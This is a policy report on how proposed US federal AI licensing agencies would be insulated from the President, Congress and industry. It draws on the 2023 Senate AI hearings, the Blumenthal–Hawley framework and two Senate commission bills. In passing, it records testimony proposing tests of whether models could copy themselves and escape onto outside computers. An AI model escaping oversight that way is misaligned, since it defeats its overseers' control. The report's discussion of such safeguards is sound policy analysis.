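# Independence provisions in US proposals for a federal AI licensing agency

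## What makes a federal regulator independent

Since 2023, US senators, expert witnesses, scholars and AI companies have proposed that a federal agency license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Under a licensing regime, a company may not develop or release certain AI systems without a government permit, which the agency can refuse or withdraw. Bills define frontier models by computing power, cost or capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December 2026. All three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, and one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require the government's approval before a company could release an advanced model.

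A company would need this kind of license to sell its main product, so it matters a good deal who can pressure the officials who grant it. Congress has been writing provisions to limit that pressure since 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern independent agency.

### What a licensing agency does

Federal agencies already license other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before the manufacturer can sell it, the Food and Drug Administration does the same for drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use all three as models for AI. They call the common method "approval regulation," in which a company must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it may sell its product.

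*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out in detail how a hypothetical AI agency could adapt the FAA's procedure. A company would tell the agency how much computation it planned to use to train a model, and if that exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations, it would have to apply for permission to train the model. The application would describe the model's design and training data, the timetable, the security measures and the abilities the company expected the model to have at intermediate points. A board of agency officials and outside machine-learning experts would review the application.

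Next, while the model trains, the agency lists the requirements for legal release and the company plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the company runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model meets the requirements, the agency grants a certificate that states where and how the company may deploy it; otherwise, the model stays off the market. Monitoring continues after release because new behaviour can surface once many people use a model. The agency can withdraw its approval and order a recall, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024. Salvador adds that a regulator that can order recalls controls release in practice, whatever its statute calls it.

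A licence could be required only at deployment, as is usual in other high-risk industries. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) doubt that this would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because a thief can copy a model, or an employee can leak it, before the company applies to release it.

Salvador places the agency inside the Department of Energy as a concrete example, but says the scheme would be equally viable in any kind of body. That seems right as a matter of procedure. But Salvador concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of safety requirements for frontier models, or how to design experiments that reliably show each one has been met. Until someone does, officials at every stage will have to use their judgement, and the outcome of an application may depend on whom they have reason to please.

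### Independence from whom

A federal regulator can face pressure from at least three sources. The President may want a licence granted to an ally or refused to a critic. Congress funds most agencies year by year and can cut the budget of one whose decisions it dislikes. The regulated companies have the most at stake and usually know the most about the product, and a regulator may come to serve them instead of the public, which is known as capture. A provision that protects against one of these pressures may do nothing about another, or make it worse. For example, an agency funded by licence fees does not need to ask Congress for money, but it depends on its licensees for revenue.

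The legal terms for agency independence concern only independence from the President. In this report, an independent agency is a federal body that is outside the departments and whose heads, by statute, the President could not remove over policy differences. An executive agency is a department, or an office within one, whose head the President can dismiss at any time. The law firm Paul, Weiss likewise defines independence by the statutory limit on removal. Others use a looser test. The *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research office, found no strict definition and listed six features that independent agencies often share, adding that an agency need not have all of them. Datla and Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed agencies feature by feature for much the same reason. All six features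 on the Congressional Research Service's list concern distance from the White House. None concerns the regulated industry, and the one about budgets covers how an agency asks for money, not whether Congress provides it.

### Provisions that limit the President

A free-standing agency has one fewer layer of command above it than an office inside a department, because it has no Secretary. A Secretary can direct the office's policy, and the President can dismiss the Secretary.

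Appointment with Senate consent means that the President nominates a leader and the Senate must confirm the choice. Senators can block a nominee they consider unqualified or too close to the White House, but confirmation gives them no control over what the leader does in office. A fixed term sets how many years the leader serves. On a commission, terms usually end in different years, so a new President cannot replace everybody at once. A holdover clause lets a member stay after their term ends until a successor takes office.

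Many independent agencies are led by a board or commission instead of a single administrator. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reasoning is that a single administrator will probably share the views of the appointing President, whereas several members will voice several views. A party cap strengthens this variety by limiting how many members may belong to one party, typically to a bare majority. The cap stops a President from filling every seat with allies, but it does not require the President to fill the remaining seats.

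Lawyers have most often treated for-cause removal protection as the decisive provision. It allows the President to dismiss a leader only for stated faults, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Courts have never settled exactly how bad the conduct must be, but a disagreement over policy does not count. Under at-will removal, by contrast, the President needs no reason. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which formally concerned one commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling's likely effect is to end for-cause protection for the heads of most agencies.

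The remaining provisions govern what an agency may do without permission. Since 1993, a presidential order has required executive agencies to send significant draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the President's own office, which checks them against the President's priorities before the agency can issue them. Independent agencies were exempt from this White House regulatory review, but the exemption came from the order itself rather than a statute, so another order could end it. Executive Order 14215 did so in February 2025, sparing only the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025). For a licensing agency, the review would cover general rules, such as one setting the tests that every model must pass, but ordinarily not decisions on individual companies' applications.

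An agency is also more independent if it can go to court with its own lawyers. The Justice Department normally represents federal agencies, so the President can influence, through the Attorney General, which cases the government brings and which agency policies it defends. Congress has allowed some agencies to use their own lawyers, usually only for certain kinds of cases. This authority, too, now gives agencies less independence than it did, because the 2025 order forbids executive branch employees to advance a legal interpretation that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's without permission from one of them.

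### Provisions on money and on industry

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. An authorization permits spending up to a certain sum, and an appropriation, usually annual, provides the money. An agency with a generous authorization but no appropriation cannot hire anyone, so the yearly vote gives Congress strong influence even over officials whom no one can dismiss.

The White House also influences agency budgets. Most agencies submit their budget requests to OMB, which may change them before they reach Congress. Congress has made exceptions for some agencies. The President must pass on the Social Security Administration's request without revision, and certain other agencies send theirs to Congress and OMB at the same time. OMB also controls the release of money after Congress appropriates it. The 2025 order instructs OMB to adjust the release of independent agencies' funds to suit the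 President's priorities, including, where the law permits, by barring spending on particular activities.

A self-funded agency draws its income from fees, levies or another standing source instead of an annual vote in Congress, so a hostile committee cannot cut off its funding simply by declining to act. Congress can still change the funding source, but only by passing a new law.

The standard provision against industry influence is a conflict-of-interest rule. It may bar officials from holding a job or shares in the companies they regulate, and some rules also restrict the jobs officials can take after they leave. These rules address personal gain but do less about the regulator's dependence on companies for information, which is perhaps the harder problem for AI. In Salvador's scheme, the applicant runs the experiments, and Salvador lists fraudulent reporting of results as one of the difficulties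 of enforcement.

### Two existing regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, is the classic example of a commission, and advocates of an independent AI regulator tend to have its structure in mind. An AI licensing agency's work would be more like that of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, an ordinary executive office that licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology.

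| | Federal Trade Commission | Bureau of Industry and Security |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Outside the departments | Inside the Commerce Department |
| Leadership | Five commissioners | One Under Secretary |
| Appointment | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent |
| Term | Seven years, with holdover | No fixed term |
| Party cap | Three of the five | None |
| Removal under the statute's wording | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | No stated limit |

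The FTC's provisions fit into one paragraph of the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, which also forbids commissioners to engage in any other business or employment. Even as written, the law leaves gaps in the commission's independence. The President picks the chairman from among the members, and a 1950 reorganization plan put the chairman in charge of most staffing, the distribution of work and the use of funds, subject to the commission's general policies. A President who could not dismiss a commissioner over policy could therefore still choose who ran the agency day to day. The statute also lets the remaining commissioners exercise all the commission's powers when seats are empty, so a commission with vacancies can act with members of only one party.

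The export bureau has almost none of these features. The U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security* requires Senate consent to the appointment but sets no term or grounds for removal. Under the Department of Commerce's *DOO 10-16* (2022), the order that defines the post, the Under Secretary exercises powers that belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who keeps the right to give policy direction on their use.

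Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, for example, the bureau has nine days after registering a licence application to take a first step, which may be to approve it, announce an intention to deny it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials. A dissenting department can appeal to a second committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The case must be resolved or reach the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on various inquiries.

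A company that faces refusal receives the legal basis in writing and has 20 days to respond. Unless the bureau changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the company then has another 45 days to appeal. A licence generally lasts four years and may carry conditions, and the bureau can suspend or revoke it without notice. These are the same stages that Salvador describes for AI. But the process deliberately gives the President the final decision on a contested application, so the White House can, within the rules, decide whether a particular company gets its licence.

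### The case for insulation and the case against

Lesniak (2025), in a memo for the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argues that multi-member boards, party balance and protected terms promote expertise and stability and shield decisions from political influence. That shield matters more in licensing, because each licence goes to one named company, whereas a general rule binds every developer. Officials who can be fired at any time may favour the President's friends or delay a critic's application without being told to.

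The case against independence is that voters cannot hold such an agency to account. They can vote out a President whose officials license a dangerous model or keep a useful one off the market, but they have no vote on a commissioner with a seven-year term. Executive Order 14215 similarly argues that officials who wield vast executive power must be under the control of "the people's elected President", and that agencies outside that control prevent the coherent execution of federal law. A decision on a frontier model may well depend on national security or on how much risk the public should bear, and people ordinarily expect elected leaders to answer for such judgments.

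## The 2023 Senate testimony and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Between May and September 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held three hearings on how to regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Days before the third hearing, the two senators published a framework for legislation in which an "independent oversight body" would license AI companies. By then senators and witnesses had spent hours discussing whether the country needed a new regulator and what powers to give it, but hardly anyone had discussed who would choose its leaders, who could dismiss them or where its money would come from. The framework doesn't specify any of these.

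### The hearing of 16 May

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in his opening statement at the first hearing that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a threshold of capabilities, according to *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing. Lindsey Graham, the full committee's senior Republican, cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model and proposed an agency that would issue AI licences and could take them away. Altman agreed, and accepted that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

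John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then demanded specific rules from each witness. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted models to have to pass tests before deployment, for example to check whether they could copy themselves and escape onto outside computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results.

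Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models would need a licence. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, with a threshold that would have to change over time. He said he would prefer to base the threshold on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create new biological agents.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, wanted a "Cabinet-level organization". He said many existing agencies could help, but the risks were so numerous and the field moved so fast that somebody had to work on them full time. Marcus also asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any product reached about 100 million people. The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine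 the argument. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it.

Marcus evidently used "Cabinet-level" to mean rank and expertise, but the term is odd for an independent regulator because Cabinet members serve at the President's pleasure. The Food and Drug Administration is also part of a department, Health and Human Services. Graham's example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is outside the departments, and its statute lets the President remove members only for stated faults. Altman and Marcus both told Graham they wanted an agency like the one he described, and nobody remarked that the agencies cited as examples had opposite relationships to the White House.

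Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to raising the matter when she asked whether the witnesses had in mind an agency like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission. Altman replied that licences would be for the much more powerful systems of the future. Marcus again cited the Food and Drug Administration, added that an AI regulator would probably need elements of several agencies, and said he was no expert. Neither addressed whether a commission should run the agency.

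Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, favoured an independent commission. He recalled that Congress had created such commissions to deal with the railroads and Wall Street, and he planned to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission with Michael Bennet of Colorado. Welch said two of the three witnesses wanted an "independent commission", although neither Altman nor Marcus had used the phrase. When he asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman worried about slowing American companies while China advanced and about burdening small firms, and Marcus worried about regulatory capture. Nobody mentioned the risk of pressure from the President or underfunding by Congress.

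### Montgomery's case for existing regulators

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. IBM favoured what she called precision regulation, which would govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, such as those that affect elections. On this view, enforcement naturally falls to the regulators who already supervise each field. Montgomery said these regulators had made clear that they could act within their own domains, and that the country should not delay addressing present harms.

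Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, answered that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. She had already told Graham that some AI tools might need a licence. When Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could also imagine the need for a specialised agency, she said "absolutely". IBM's position had softened considerably by the end of the morning.

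Relying on existing regulators would also have made oversight more independent for some uses of AI than for others. A company might answer to a bipartisan commission for one use of its model and to a presidential appointee inside a department for another. Montgomery did not discuss this, and no senator asked her about it.

### Who would run the agency

After Altman listed his rules, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer them. "I love my current job," Altman replied, to laughter. Kennedy asked whether anyone else would be, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

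This exchange was the closest anyone came to discussing how the agency would get its leaders. The head of a company that would need a licence had offered to recommend the people who would grant it. Such an offer has an innocent explanation, because a regulator needs people who understand the technology and many of them work for the companies that build it. But Kennedy did not ask who would make the final choice or whether the Senate would have to confirm it.

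Blumenthal, a former federal prosecutor who had also been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, doubted that a new agency would achieve much by itself. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them." He added that for every success in government regulation, one could think of five failures.

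Secure tenure for the agency's leaders would not fix a shortage of scientists. Blumenthal discussed how much the agency would need but not whether Congress or the licensees should pay for it.

Hawley doubted the idea of an agency because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. He proposed letting people who had been harmed sue AI companies directly. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits but thought them too slow, since a case can take a decade or more.

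### The hearings of July and September

Blumenthal opened the second hearing, on 25 July, by saying he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. In the record, which the Senate Judiciary Committee also published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said the body could be called an administration or an office, and that the language mattered less than its enforcement power and resources. This is true of the name, but not of the choice between an office inside a department and a free-standing agency.

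Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and by the government's national security experts. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency should administer the tests, as long as they were in place by about 2025 or 2026.

Amodei asked for funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and for a national programme to give researchers computing resources. He explained that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that a regulator that could not measure a risk would be a rubber stamp. His request was more precise than any made in May, but it was for research on measurement, not for the regulator itself.

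Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked for a single agency. He said that other countries would need a single American body to deal with, and that Congress could not write every rule in advance because nobody knew which rules would be needed in two or three years. Bengio did not draw the connection, but his second reason makes the agency's independence more important, because if Congress leaves most of the rules to the agency, anyone who can control its leaders can decide what those rules are.

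Bengio wanted several allied countries to work together on defences against rogue AI, partly because one of their governments might someday stop being democratic. He did not apply this concern about political control to a federal licensing agency.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought an agency was unavoidable because AI might one day produce most of the country's economic output. But he said no government body could match the industry's resources. By his figures, roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups aiming for human-level AI, about ten times the funding of the National Science Foundation.

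Russell proposed compulsory recalls. If a system broke certain rules, the company would have to take it off the market until it could show that the same thing would never happen again. This partly answers Blumenthal's warning, because the company would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding the system. But officials would still face pressure, since someone at the agency would have to order the recall and the company would have good reason to ask the White House to stop it.

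At the third hearing, on 12 September, Brad Smith testified as president of Microsoft, which had published its own written blueprint. He called for licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and for an agency "that is independent" and able to exercise real oversight (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). In his opening statement he did not explain what the agency should be independent of. Smith told Blumenthal that a licensing regime was indispensable in some cases but that one agency could not handle everything. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI involved.

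William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, placed more emphasis on the laws that already govern each industry. He said that services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing where necessary, while other uses could face less strict licensing.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought much of the debate was about the wrong things. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that companies would turn into box-checking exercises. He asked Congress to impose duties of loyalty and care on companies, and to ban some practices outright, such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. His criticism bears on the value of independence, though his opening statement did not discuss a regulator's form. Who can dismiss an agency's head will make little difference if the law only requires the agency to check that paperwork is complete.

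The table shows what each witness said aloud about the regulator's design. It covers all of the May and July hearings, but only the opening statements and Smith's reply to Blumenthal from the September hearing.

| Witness | Preferred regulator | Placement | Appointment | Removal | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | New licensing agency | No | Offered to recommend people | No | No |
| Marcus | New agency with safety review | "Cabinet-level" | No | No | For safety research only |
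| Montgomery | Existing regulators | Existing agencies | No | No | Agreed that existing regulators lack resources |
| Amodei | New or existing agency | No preference | No | No | For NIST and research computing |
| Bengio | One agile agency | No | No | No | For safety research only |
| Russell | An overall agency | No | No | No | Said industry would outspend any agency |
| Smith | Independent agency, alongside existing ones | No | No | No | No |
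| Dally | Licensing by sector | No | No | No | No |
| Hartzog | None specified | No | No | No | No |

### The framework clause by clause

Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework, which is about a page long and has five parts. The part on licensing has a heading and five sentences.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework's licensing provision covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators set no threshold of computing power, cost or capability. Although the heading refers to a licensing regime, they wrote that companies should "register" with the oversight body, which is normally a much lighter duty than obtaining a licence.

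The framework's second sentence would require a licensed developer to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. It requires a testing programme but sets no result that a particular model must achieve, whereas under Altman's plan a model could fail and stay off the market. Hartzog's complaint about box-checking has some merit here, since a company could maintain every programme and still release a dangerous model. The text also does not expressly give the body power to refuse or withdraw a licence, although the licence conditions would mean little without that power.

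The body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this excludes companies that already hold a licence, but that is probably just loose drafting. The body would also cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general concurrent authority to enforce the same law. Blumenthal and Hawley had both been attorneys general of their own states.

Concurrent enforcement would give some protection against White House interference, though the senators did not present it that way. The President does not appoint or dismiss state attorneys general, so if the President told the federal body to leave a favoured company alone, a state could still sue that company. But states could not help a company whose licence application the federal body had refused for political reasons, because they would have no power to grant licences.

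Under the fourth sentence, the body should report on technological developments and on economic effects such as job losses. Under the fifth, staff "must be subject to strong conflict of interest rules" to limit capture and the movement of officials between the agency and the industry. This is the only one of the five sentences that uses "must" instead of "should". The senators did not specify the rules.

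The rest of the framework covers liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Two of its provisions would make it harder for a captured agency to protect the industry. People could sue AI companies for harm without waiting for the oversight body to act. Blumenthal had recommended this in July as a check on capture. The body would also have to keep a public database of models and serious incidents, so outsiders could see when it had failed to respond to an incident. The national security part calls for export controls on advanced models and hardware but gives the new body no role in them.

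### What the framework leaves out

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework does not specify whether the oversight body would stand alone or belong to a department. It also does not specify whether one person or several would lead it, who would appoint them, whether the Senate would have to confirm them, how long they would serve, or on what grounds anyone could remove them. It has no provision on funding, so the body might rely on annual appropriations, fees from the companies it licenses, or another source. It does not address White House review of the body's rules or whether the body's own lawyers could represent it in court.

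The framework was never a bill. Blumenthal said at the September hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the text to invite comment, and Smith praised it for not trying to answer every question. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023. But AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected a copy in September 2024, and its entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, still gives the status as "proposed". In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill on testing advanced AI that would give the work to the Department of Energy, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

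### What "independent" can mean without a mechanism

The framework contains no mechanism for ensuring the oversight body's independence, so readers have to infer from context what the body would be independent of. At least three answers are plausible.

In the framework's call for an independent oversight body, "independent" may mean independent of the AI companies. This reading has the best support in the text, because the only safeguard the senators set for the body's staff is a conflict-of-interest rule. It also fits how people used the word at the hearings. In May, Blumenthal asked about independent testing labs, Altman wanted independent audits, and Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before release. In each case, someone other than the developer would judge the product. The framework also uses the word this way when it asks companies to give data to "independent researchers".

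Independence can also mean separation from existing agencies. Blumenthal told the September hearing that the oversight body would have its own expertise and work with other agencies to enforce the law, which suggests a separate organisation. But separation alone would not protect the body's head from dismissal by the President, who can remove the heads of several free-standing agencies at will.

The third is the President. Lawyers would usually assume this meaning, and Welch seems to have had it in mind when he spoke of a commission. It also most needs statutory language, because when Congress creates a post that the President fills and does not mention removal, courts ordinarily allow the President to dismiss the holder for any reason. A bill that copied only the framework's wording would therefore probably create a regulator whom the President could fire at will.

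A statute could comply with the framework by creating a five-member commission with fixed terms, a party cap and protection from removal. Arguably, it could also comply by creating an office in the Commerce Department whose head serves at the President's pleasure, provided that its staff were under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The two regulators would behave very differently if a President wanted a licence for a friend. The framework therefore leaves open whether the regulator would be independent of the White House, and Blumenthal and Hawley could each support it without agreeing on that question.

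### Does licensing protect incumbents?

At the May hearing, some supporters of licensing themselves raised the objection that it favours established companies. Marcus warned that a regime might look like action while putting so much burden on developers that "only the big players can do it". Altman said that regulators should not impose burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. Blumenthal added that rules can enable "the big guys to get bigger". Much of the cost of an application, such as lawyers, tests and audits, is the same for large and small applicants, so it is hardest for new companies to bear. The company that asks for a rule may well be the one that benefits, which is a reason for caution when the head of a leading developer requests licensing.

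Altman replied that the threshold would solve the problem. Only the most capable models would need a licence, and start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the line would work under lighter rules. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He also argued that training a frontier model already costs so much that only a few companies can do it, with or without licensing. He told Booker that a small number of companies is easier to watch, though he wanted enough competitors to give consumers a choice. Marcus was less comfortable with having so few companies and feared a "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies shape what people believe.

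The reply is a good one for a regime with a high threshold, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford an application. It is also a fairly good answer to the complaint that licensing would crush open-source work. In July, Amodei and Bengio both said that most open-source software is valuable and harmless. They were concerned about the uncontrolled release of very large models, which developers cannot take back once other people have copies. Amodei pointed out that the organisations behind such releases can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

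It works much less well for the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley wrote. Their second category, models for high-risk situations, depends on use rather than size, so a start-up with a modest facial recognition product would have to register alongside OpenAI. The only marker for their first category is GPT-4. That covered a handful of companies in 2023, but as a fixed standard it would now cover many smaller developers, because models of that ability have become common. Altman had told Ossoff that any threshold would have to change with the technology. The agency would have to decide when and how much to change it, and the leading companies would have both an interest in the decision and the best technical knowledge to argue about it.

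## Bills for a free-standing commission

Two days after the May 2023 hearing, Peter Welch and Michael Bennet introduced the commission bill that Welch had mentioned there. Ten weeks later, Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed another. Graham had asked at the May hearing for an agency that could take licences away. Both bills would create a regulator outside the executive departments. They are full statutory texts, so they settle many questions that Blumenthal and Hawley left open.

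The Bennet-Welch and Warren-Graham bills are useful as designs for a free-standing technology regulator. Bennet and Welch set out in detail how it would make rules, gather information and go to court, and Warren and Graham added a licence that a company could lose. Both bills were aimed mainly at social networks, search engines and online marketplaces, and neither would require a company to get a frontier model approved before release.

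### The Digital Platform Commission Act

Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, first introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act on 12 May 2022. Bennet (2022), in *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022*, argued that Congress had for years failed to keep pace with the technology industry, reacting to problems only after they arose, and would probably keep failing without a new approach. The bill would create a commission for a single sector, which Bennet's press release called an "expert federal body", according to Hendrix (2022) in *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*. Welch, then a member of the House, introduced a companion bill a week later. Both bills died in committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan's pages *Digital Platform Commission Act* (2022) and *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022).

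The second version, S. 1671, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 May 2023. It is also defunct, according to AGORA's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023).

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary among its users or between users and sellers. The definition extends to what the service itself offers its users, "including content primarily generated by algorithmic processes". These processes may use machine learning to make decisions, generate content or choose what a user sees. On a plain reading, the definition covers public chatbots. The senators evidently had such products in mind, because the bill's findings name generative AI as a technology that could magnify existing harms.

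Many AI companies would probably fall outside the bill's strictest rules, though. The commission could write special rules for "systemically important" platforms, such as requirements for audits of their algorithms and regular public assessments of the harmful content they spread. But a platform qualifies only if it has "significant engagement among users", such as groups or shared posts. Chatbot users mostly interact with the model rather than one another, so these rules might not cover a company whose only product was a chatbot, however capable its model was. The commission could ask about a model still in training only if the developer already ran a platform.

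S. 1671 would not create a licensing requirement. The word "licensee" appears once, in a clause about who receives copies of investigation reports, and seems to be left over from an almost identical sentence in the Communications Act of 1934. The commission would regulate through general rules and what a summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office (2024) calls "voluntary or enforceable behavioral codes". A Code Council with industry members would draft those codes. The commission could order a company to stop a violation or compensate its victims, and could fine a platform up to 15 percent of its annual global revenue.

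The commission could arguably create a licensing requirement by rule. The bill lists the safety of algorithmic processes among the commission's purposes and allows any rule that carries out the act. The commission could also order a company to refrain from something that "will violate" the law, so a rule requiring tests before release would have some force. But the Supreme Court has held since 2022 that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a step of major economic and political significance. A permit requirement for the whole AI industry would surely be such a step, so Congress would have to write licensing into the statute if it wanted it.

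### The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act

Senators Warren and Graham included a licence in their commission bill, S. 2597, which they introduced on 27 July 2023. It went to the Judiciary Committee. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) would create the new commission by amending the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law. The bill covers competition, transparency, privacy and national security. The Washington Times (2023) compared the proposed body to the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It resembles the nuclear regulator in form, but its licence works quite differently.

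Title VI would create a licensing office and require the operators of dominant platforms to hold a licence. It also covers revocation and the certification of compliance. According to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, dominant platforms such as Facebook, Google and Amazon would risk losing their licences if they repeatedly violated the law. On that description, losing the licence is a sanction for misconduct, and there is no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration's power to refuse a drug simply because its maker has not shown that it is safe.

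The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 already sets a minimum procedure for revoking a federal licence. An agency must normally tell the licensee in writing what conduct is at issue and give it a chance to comply before starting proceedings. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The safety exception would matter a great deal for frontier models, since a regulator that discovered a dangerous capability might not want to wait for the company to correct it.

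The choice of what to license also affects how much pressure the regulator would face. Officials would hesitate to revoke Amazon's licence because millions of customers and sellers depend on its service, and the company would have strong reason to appeal to the White House. Refusing approval for one new model is a smaller step, because the developer can keep selling its older ones. A frontier AI bill could therefore borrow Warren and Graham's licensing office but would do better to license models than companies.

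The title of Lenhart (2023), *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, puts AI first, giving it more prominence than it has in the licence. Only companies that operated a dominant platform would need a licence, however powerful a developer's model was. Google would have been covered in 2023 because of its size as a platform, not its AI research.

The privacy duties in S. 2597 would apply to any company that handles personal data and is subject to the Federal Trade Commission Act, including most AI developers. The bill also defines an algorithm to include a process "as it evolves over time, not just at its original point of creation". That wording would be worth copying because developers often change a model after release, and a licence that covered only the original version would soon be out of date.

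Warren and Graham's commission would share enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. If the commission came under pressure to leave a company alone, another agency could still act. But the President can fire the Attorney General, so the White House could also use the Justice Department against a company that the commission had decided not to pursue.

### What standing apart from a department gives

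S. 1671 is the clearest example of how a commission benefits from having no Secretary above it. The commission would hold its powers directly, whereas the export bureau uses powers delegated by the Secretary of Commerce. No other official could reverse the commission's rules or orders, and a company that wanted to challenge one would have to go to court.

Five commissioners would decide by vote, and three would be a quorum. The bill does not require a majority of all five. In a 1967 case about the FTC, the Supreme Court held that a majority of a quorum can normally act for a commission, so two members could decide a matter at a meeting of three. The White House would still have to persuade more than one person, and the commission would have to record every vote. But the President would choose the chair, who would run the commission as its chief executive and speak for it to other agencies.

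Section 9 allows the commission to make rules by the usual federal process, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains its final decision. Repealing a rule takes the same steps. Under section 6, vacancies do not limit the remaining members' powers, except as provided in section 9(e), on the "repeal of prior rules". But section 9 has no subsection (e). The drafters may have planned to stop a commission with vacancies from repealing earlier rules and then dropped the idea, or they may have left the text out by mistake. Without such a limit, a President could leave two seats empty and the other three commissioners could repeal a safety rule that all five had adopted.

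Section 6(i) of S. 1671 would let the commission collect whatever information it thought necessary from platforms "without regard to any final determination" by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that act, an agency normally needs OMB's approval to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. This could apply even to a regulator of a few frontier developers, because OMB's regulations generally count questions in a general rule, or questions to most of an industry, as reaching ten. Existing independent commissions can override OMB's refusal by majority vote, but section 6(i) would go further. A licensing agency would badly need this power because it can't judge an application without information that only the developer has.

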